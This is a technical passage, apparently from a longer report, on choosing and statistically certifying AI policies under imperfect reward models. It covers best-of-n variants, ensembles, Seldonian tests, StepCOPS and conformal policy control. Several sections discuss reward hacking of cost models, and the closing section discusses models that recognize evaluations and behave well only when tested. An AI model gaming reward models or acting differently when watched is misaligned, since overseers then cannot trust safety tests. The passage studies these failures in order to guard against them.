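| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve cases, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-n substantially hurt performance and pessimism prevented the drop. The comparison is also biased toward pessimism, because pessimism used the best β for each case while best-of-n used a fixed pool size.

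The ideal β depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows. If β is too small, the floor is too low to be useful, and if it is too large, the rule ignores good information in the scores.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) criticizes InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it penalizes every unusual response equally, whether or not the selector is likely to misjudge it. The paper's method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each response is and lowers its score accordingly.

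The method trains a small neural network, the predictor, to reproduce some of the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. The predictor does this well on responses like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The corrected score is:

proxy score − λ · (prediction error)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer takes the response with the highest corrected score. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses, but no human labels.

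Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the responses, and OASST scored them. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
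| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination also beat 79.3%, the best result the reward model achieved alone at any pool size. On the other two sets, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar response. That result reflects how badly this reward model handled those questions as much as it reflects the strength of the method.

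Part of the gain may come from format, because an unfamiliarity measure can detect that an answer lacks the required format without detecting a mistake in its arithmetic. In a problem where Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, a long, orderly answer halved the wrong person's amount and omitted the required format. The reward model ranked it first among 1,000 responses, and the cautious ranking put it 996th. A short, correct answer to another problem, in the required format, rose from 976th to first.

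Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activity about twice as accurately as the small ones, but gave slightly lower final accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that a predictor that is too good also reproduces the activity for unusual responses well, so it no longer detects them.

Caution still takes a maximum, so the only general limit on its risk is N times the base risk. Similarly, *When to use quantilization* argues that a rule maximizing a weighted sum of score and familiarity tends to settle on a single action, which may carry unlimited hidden harm. Caution can also reject an excellent response for being original and accept an unsafe one that looks normal. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning.

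### Adapting to the highest scores

The right amount of caution may vary between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate it from the top scores in each pool. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and sorted from the highest down, they calculate:

κ = average of ln[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)] over the top K scores

K is about the square root of the pool size. This formula is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. A large κ means that the gap between a score and the maximum shrinks quickly toward the top of the ranking, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail. The rule then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a chosen midpoint, and gives each candidate a weight of:

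[1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α−1))

When α is near 1, the weighting is exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When α is 2, the weights increase linearly with the score, which is a simplified form of pessimism.

For example, suppose K = 3 and κ₀ = 0.1. A pool with top four scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gives κ = 1.39 and α = 1.93. A pool with top four scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.505 and 0.5 gives κ = 0.02 and α = 1.19. If λ = 0.1, a perfect score gets about 12 times the weight of a zero score in the first pool and about 270 times in the second.

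Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and chatbot responses judged by a separate reward model. In their plots, the true value reached by best-of-n and soft best-of-n often declined in large pools, while pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached a higher true value than pessimism.

The rule is easy to use because it needs only the scores, but the estimate can't distinguish a heavy tail caused by the selector's errors from one caused by candidates that really are excellent. Hsu and colleagues say that the estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can mislead when the scores form several clusters. Safe and unsafe candidates could form such clusters if their typical scores differ.

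### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models give one candidate scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, and another 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7. Averaging favors the first candidate, 0.80 to 0.75, but taking the lowest score favors the second, 0.7 to 0.5.

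Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimization. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, because the models in an ensemble can make similar mistakes.

Averaging the scores of three models with errors of equal size reduces the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 16% if they are as correlated as those of the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. Correlated errors also weaken the rule of taking the minimum score, since it rejects an unsafe candidate only if at least one model gives it a low score. Taking the minimum also rejects good candidates that only one model scores low.

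### Comparing the rules

The table gives the limit on unsafe choices as a multiple of the base risk. Any rule that picks one of N candidates also has a limit of N times the base risk. The limits for soft best-of-n, pessimism and Best-of-Tails assume scores between 0 and 1.

For the first five rules, the last column gives the average score percentile of the chosen candidate, assuming evenly spread scores. Each rule is set so that the highest-scoring candidates are ten times as likely as in the source. A higher percentile means the rule gives up less reward for the same protection.

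| Rule | What the developer needs to know | Limit on rare unsafe choices | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A safe pool size | N | 91st percentile |
| Quantilizer | A source with low enough risk | 1/q | 95th percentile |
| Soft best-of-n | A suitable temperature | e^(1/λ) | 90th percentile |
| Best-of-Poisson | A safe average pool size | μ + 1 | 90th percentile |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A suitable β | About 1 + 1/β | 93rd percentile |
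| HedgeTune | True values for a calibration sample | That of the rule it tunes | Low if the sample is representative |
| Caution | What ordinary responses look like | N, or less if unsafe candidates look unfamiliar | Loses good but unusual candidates |
| Best-of-Tails | Suitable λ and κ₀ | Between 1 + 1/λ and e^(1/λ) | Varies with each pool's scores |
| Ensemble | Scores from several different models | N, or less if the models disagree about unsafe candidates | Loses good candidates when models disagree |

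The quantilizer's guarantee is the easiest to rely on because it doesn't depend on the size of the selector's errors or the range of its scores. But it only limits how much selection can increase a risk already in the source.

None of these rules can detect an unsafe candidate whose scores from the selector look ordinary and safe. If two pools have identical scores, but one candidate is safe in the first pool and unsafe in the second, a rule that uses only the scores must treat that candidate the same way in both. Caution and ensembles use more measurements, but the same argument applies if those are identical too. If unsafe candidates in the running example had the same range of scores as safe ones, every rule in the table would choose an unsafe policy 90% of the time, at any pool size and any setting.

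## Certifying the chosen policy with fresh test data

A policy's score on the tests used to select it is poor evidence that it is safe. Suppose each of 100 policies fails in 1% of situations, and a developer tests every policy in 300 of them. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so there is a 99% chance that at least one has a perfect record. The developer would pick a policy with a perfect record, but it would fail three times on average in 300 new situations.

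If the developer had picked the policy before testing it, a perfect record would have been fairly strong evidence of a failure rate below 1%. Here it mostly reflects the number of policies tested. The standard remedy, data splitting, is to choose the policy with one part of the data and test it on another. Luck in the first part can affect which policy is chosen, but not how that policy performs on the second part.

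### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a requirement for algorithms that learn from data. If D is the data and a(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm returns, the requirement is:

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures undesirable behavior, with any value above zero being unacceptable, and δ is the highest tolerable probability of returning an unacceptable solution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets this requirement Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user has to define g but doesn't need to know its value for any policy.

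A common design, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate.
3. Test the candidate on the second part and calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

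An unacceptable candidate can pass only if the bound falls below the candidate's true g, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds for any method of choosing the candidate, including taking the top score from a huge pool. "No Solution Found" counts as a safe result, so the developer needs a fallback, such as the existing model.

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes. A policy set the amount of insulin to inject before a meal, and a new policy was unacceptable if it made dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the existing treatment. A standard algorithm often proposed unacceptable policies, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed one, and it could improve on the existing treatment with three to six months of data.

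They also used records of 43,303 university students to predict grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted men's grades too high and women's too low. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

### Certifying a fine-tuned language model

Chittepu and colleagues applied the procedure to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on human judgments of harmfulness. A fine-tuned model is acceptable if the average cost of its responses is no higher than a chosen threshold.

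For m test responses with average cost c and standard deviation s, the upper bound on the true average is:

c + t · s/√m

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for a large test set with δ set to 10%. Suppose the threshold is 0, the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 4. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.02 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, the same average gives a bound of +0.06, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

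A model whose average cost was exactly at the threshold would usually fail this test, so Chittepu and colleagues trained the model to keep its average cost plus a safety margin below the threshold. The margin was twice the one in the final test, plus an allowance for noise in the small training batches.

In 30 runs with the smallest model and δ at 10%, every candidate passed the safety test and was acceptable on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would show with 95% confidence that the procedure returns an unacceptable model less than 9.5% of the time, just under the 10% limit. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not independent. And because every candidate was acceptable, the experiment could not show whether the test rejects unacceptable ones.

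Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost without the margin or the final test. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Both methods produced acceptable models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method did at −9 and −12. They did only one run per threshold. Any real advantage came from the stricter training, because the final test can reject a model but can't improve it.

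The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It judged the response less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

The safety test used new prompts but the same cost model that had guided training, so it couldn't detect a model that had learned to exploit the cost model's faults.

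### How many tests does certification take?

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 0.1% of situations, and will accept only a perfect record. A policy that fails at rate q gets through n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a policy at the limit, this probability must be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If the developer tests K candidates, each unsafe one has its own chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. The Bonferroni correction therefore allows each candidate only a 5%/K chance of passing by luck, which keeps the total at 5% or less. The number of tests becomes:

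n ≈ (ln K + 3)/q

| Candidates tested | Failure-free tests needed for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 10,000 | 12,200 |

Going from one candidate to 10,000 only quadruples the number of test situations. All the candidates can face the same situations, because the correction doesn't require their results to be independent. But the developer still has to run every candidate, so certifying 100 of them takes about 760,000 runs. Testing a single candidate chosen beforehand with other data takes only 2,995 runs, but leaves no alternative if it fails.

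Retesting until something passes has no such protection. If the developer applies the uncorrected test of 2,995 situations to one borderline policy after another, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes exceeds 50% after 14 policies and reaches 99.4% after 100. The same is true of testing a single borderline policy repeatedly on fresh situations.

A developer can validly retest by making each attempt stricter than the last. For example, attempt j could allow a lucky pass with probability 5%/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to no more than 5% over any number of attempts. The first attempt would need about 3,700 failure-free tests and the hundredth about 12,200. The developer may learn from each failure before producing the next candidate, as long as every attempt uses new test situations. Reusing old ones would bring back the overfitting that builds up over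 rounds of development.

Strict tests also reject some good policies. A policy that fails once in 10,000 situations has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure, and a 47% chance of getting through 7,598. Allowing one failure would let more of these policies pass, but the single-candidate test would then need about 4,700 situations rather than 2,995.

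A policy that passes a test at 95% confidence can have a less than 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on the share of candidates that are safe. If 10% of candidates meet the safety standard, and 90% of those and 5% of the rest pass the test, a candidate that passes has a 67% chance of meeting the standard.

### Certifying a whole pool with StepCOPS

A good average can hide a small share of very bad responses. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, therefore certify a floor for each policy, which is a score that its responses fall below no more than 10% of the time. Their method handles a whole pool at once:

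1. Fix the candidates and the scoring method in advance.
2. Run every candidate on 4,000 prompts. Propose as its floor the score that 7.5% of its responses fall below.
3. Run every candidate on 2,500 new prompts, and count the responses that score below its proposed floor.
4. Calculate a p-value for each floor. This is the probability of a count at least as low if 10% of the candidate's responses really fall below the floor.
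5. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest. With K candidates, certify the first floor if its p-value is at most 0.05/K, the next if its p-value is at most 0.05/(K − 1), and so on. Stop at the first one that misses its limit.
6. Choose the candidate with the highest certified floor. Abstain if there is no certified floor, or if the highest is below a minimum set in advance.

Step 5 is Holm's method, published in 1979. To see why it works, suppose that m of the proposed floors are too high. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all m are still untested, so the limit is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m has a p-value that low is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. Like the Bonferroni correction, the method doesn't require the candidates' scores to be independent.

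Holm's method can certify more floors than the Bonferroni correction because its limit becomes less strict after each floor it certifies. In one example with 24 candidates, 209 of a candidate's 2,500 responses fell below its proposed floor of 62.4, compared with the 250 expected if the true share were 10%. The p-value was 0.0029, the tenth lowest, which was above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0021 but below Holm's tenth limit of 0.0033. This candidate had the highest certified floor, so using Holm's method changed which policy was chosen.

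The 24 candidates were all the combinations of six small open models, two system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and two levels of randomness. Three AI judges scored their responses from 0 to 100 on 11 benchmarks covering harmful requests, toxicity, truthfulness, factual accuracy and unnecessary refusals. The final score was the median score minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest, so disagreement among the judges lowered it. The table shows averages over 500 repetitions, each with a new sample of prompts.

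| Selection rule | Average score | 10th percentile | Certified floor | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 82.4 | 49.6 | None | 0% |
| Highest floor, Bonferroni | 78.1 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 5.6% |
| Highest floor, StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 2.4% |

The candidate with the highest average score ranked only 18th by 10th-percentile score. The policy StepCOPS chose had an average about four points lower than that candidate's, but a 10th percentile more than 15 points higher. The chosen policy's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, consistent with the 95% guarantee.

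The abstention rate depends on how high the proposed floors are and how much data the developer has for checking them. Moving the proposed floor from the score that 7.5% of responses fall below to the score that 9% fall below raised the certified floor to 63.0 but raised abstentions to 12.6%. Checking the original floors on 500 prompts instead of 2,500 lowered the certified floor to 55.1 and raised abstentions to 18.4%.

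### The best average above a safety floor

StepCOPS chooses the policy with the highest floor, but a developer may prefer the one with the best average among policies that are safe enough. Shihab and colleagues describe a separate rule for this, based on a simpler method that calculates a floor for every candidate from one set of data. The developer sets a minimum floor and picks the candidate with the highest average among those that reach it. This choice needs no further correction, because there is a 95% chance that all the floors are valid at once.

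That guarantee avoids the earlier problem with filtering for safety and then maximizing reward. The 5% limit applies to the whole pool, so there is usually no wrongly certified candidate to pick when maximizing reward.

Shihab and colleagues tried both rules on simulated control tasks. Choosing the policy with the highest floor earned about 9% less average reward than choosing the one with the highest estimated average. The combined rule recovered most of that loss.

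A floor at the 10th percentile doesn't limit how bad the lowest 10% of responses can be. A policy could meet it and still do something disastrous once in 100 responses. StepCOPS could use a stricter percentile, but 2,500 prompts would be too few to certify that 99.9% of responses meet the floor, because the p-value would be 8% even if every test response met it.

### How far can a policy move from a safe one?

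A developer who already has an acceptably safe policy can use it to limit a new one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine the safe policy with a policy optimized for reward. In each situation, the combined policy takes an action with probability proportional to:

min(optimized probability, β × safe probability)

As β increases, the combined policy behaves less like the safe policy and more like the optimized one. Suppose the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, while the optimized policy chooses them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The combined policy then chooses C 4% of the time if β is 2 and 17% of the time if β is 10. Like a quantilizer, the rule limits how much more likely a rare action can become, but here the data determine how strict the limit is.

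The developer has recorded outcomes only from the safe policy. To estimate the risk of a combined policy, the method weights each outcome by how much more likely the combined policy is than the safe policy to take the same action. An outcome counts double if the combined policy is twice as likely to take that action. This weighting cannot estimate the risk of actions that the safe policy never takes.

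Prinster and colleagues start with the most cautious β and raise it step by step. At each step they add an allowance for the worst possible outcome on the next case, and they stop before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. Estimating the risk for many values of β and taking the largest that looks safe would favor values whose risk the data happen to underestimate, which is the winner's curse again. With the stepwise method, a larger β can't be chosen just because its own estimate happens to be low, since every smaller value must pass too.

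They tested the method on a simplified version of protein design, in which a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of them invalid because they broke the task's rules. Without risk control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The method kept that share under control. With moderate limits above 60%, the search also found slightly better sequences than it did with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Limits that loose would be useless for serious harms, but the result shows that controlling risk doesn't always reduce performance.

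The guarantee also allows the true risk to exceed the chosen limit by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one recorded outcome were different. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the proof does not cover.

### High-probability and average guarantees

Seldonian algorithms and StepCOPS limit the probability of certifying a policy that doesn't meet the standard. Conformal policy control limits the average risk over all the datasets the developer might have collected.

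Suppose the limit on harmful actions is 5%. One time in ten, the data are misleading and the resulting policy does harm in half its actions. The rest of the time, the policy never does harm. The average rate of harm is exactly 5%, which satisfies the average guarantee. But a 95% high-probability guarantee is violated, because there is a 10% chance of getting a policy far above the limit.

A high-probability guarantee can also allow an average harm rate above the guaranteed limit. If 95% of the resulting policies do harm in 5% of their actions and the rest do harm in every action, the average harm rate is nearly 10%.

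An average guarantee suits a developer who makes many small deployments, since good results in some offset bad results in others. A developer who releases a single large model has no other deployments to offset a bad result, so a high-probability guarantee is more informative. A strict enough average guarantee also gives a high-probability guarantee. For example, if the average risk is at most 0.25%, the chance that the chosen policy's risk exceeds 5% is at most 5%.

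### Do the results apply in use?

All these guarantees assume that the test cases resemble those in deployment. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after training, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose a policy always fails on one kind of request and never on any other. If that kind makes up 0.05% of the test cases, the policy meets a 0.1% limit on failures. But if users discover the fault and such requests grow to 5% of the total, the policy fails 5% of the time. If no situation is more than r times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate is at most r times the certified rate. OpenAI tried to make testing more realistic by simulating internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misaligned behavior (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

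The test cases must also be independent of one another. In the simulated control tasks, Shihab and colleagues found that all the certified floors were valid 95.7% of the time when each case was a separate run, but as little as 83.9% of the time when the cases were successive pieces of the same runs.

A certificate's value also depends on how well harm is measured. If a judge detects half the failures of every kind, a certified rate of 0.1% means a true rate of up to 0.2%. If the judge never detects one kind of failure, the certificate doesn't limit how often that kind occurs. Shihab and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the judges' scores and not human safety. When they reworded refusals without changing the meaning, one judge's score moved by more than 20 points in 19.6% of cases, and the combined score did so in 8.9%. In the control tasks, the actual 10th percentile was worse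 than the estimated one in about 24% of the 140 combinations of policy and task they checked.

The hardest assumption to check is that a policy behaves the same way in tests as in use. Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model shows significant rates of this evaluation awareness, which the model doesn't always mention in its written reasoning. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models did. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions that for this model, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

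A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. But suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a random 41.1% of tests. Only about 1,764 of 2,995 clean results would then be informative, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.17%. A developer could correct for that by running more tests. More tests won't help if the model instead recognizes exactly those in which it would otherwise misbehave, because it will pass all of them.
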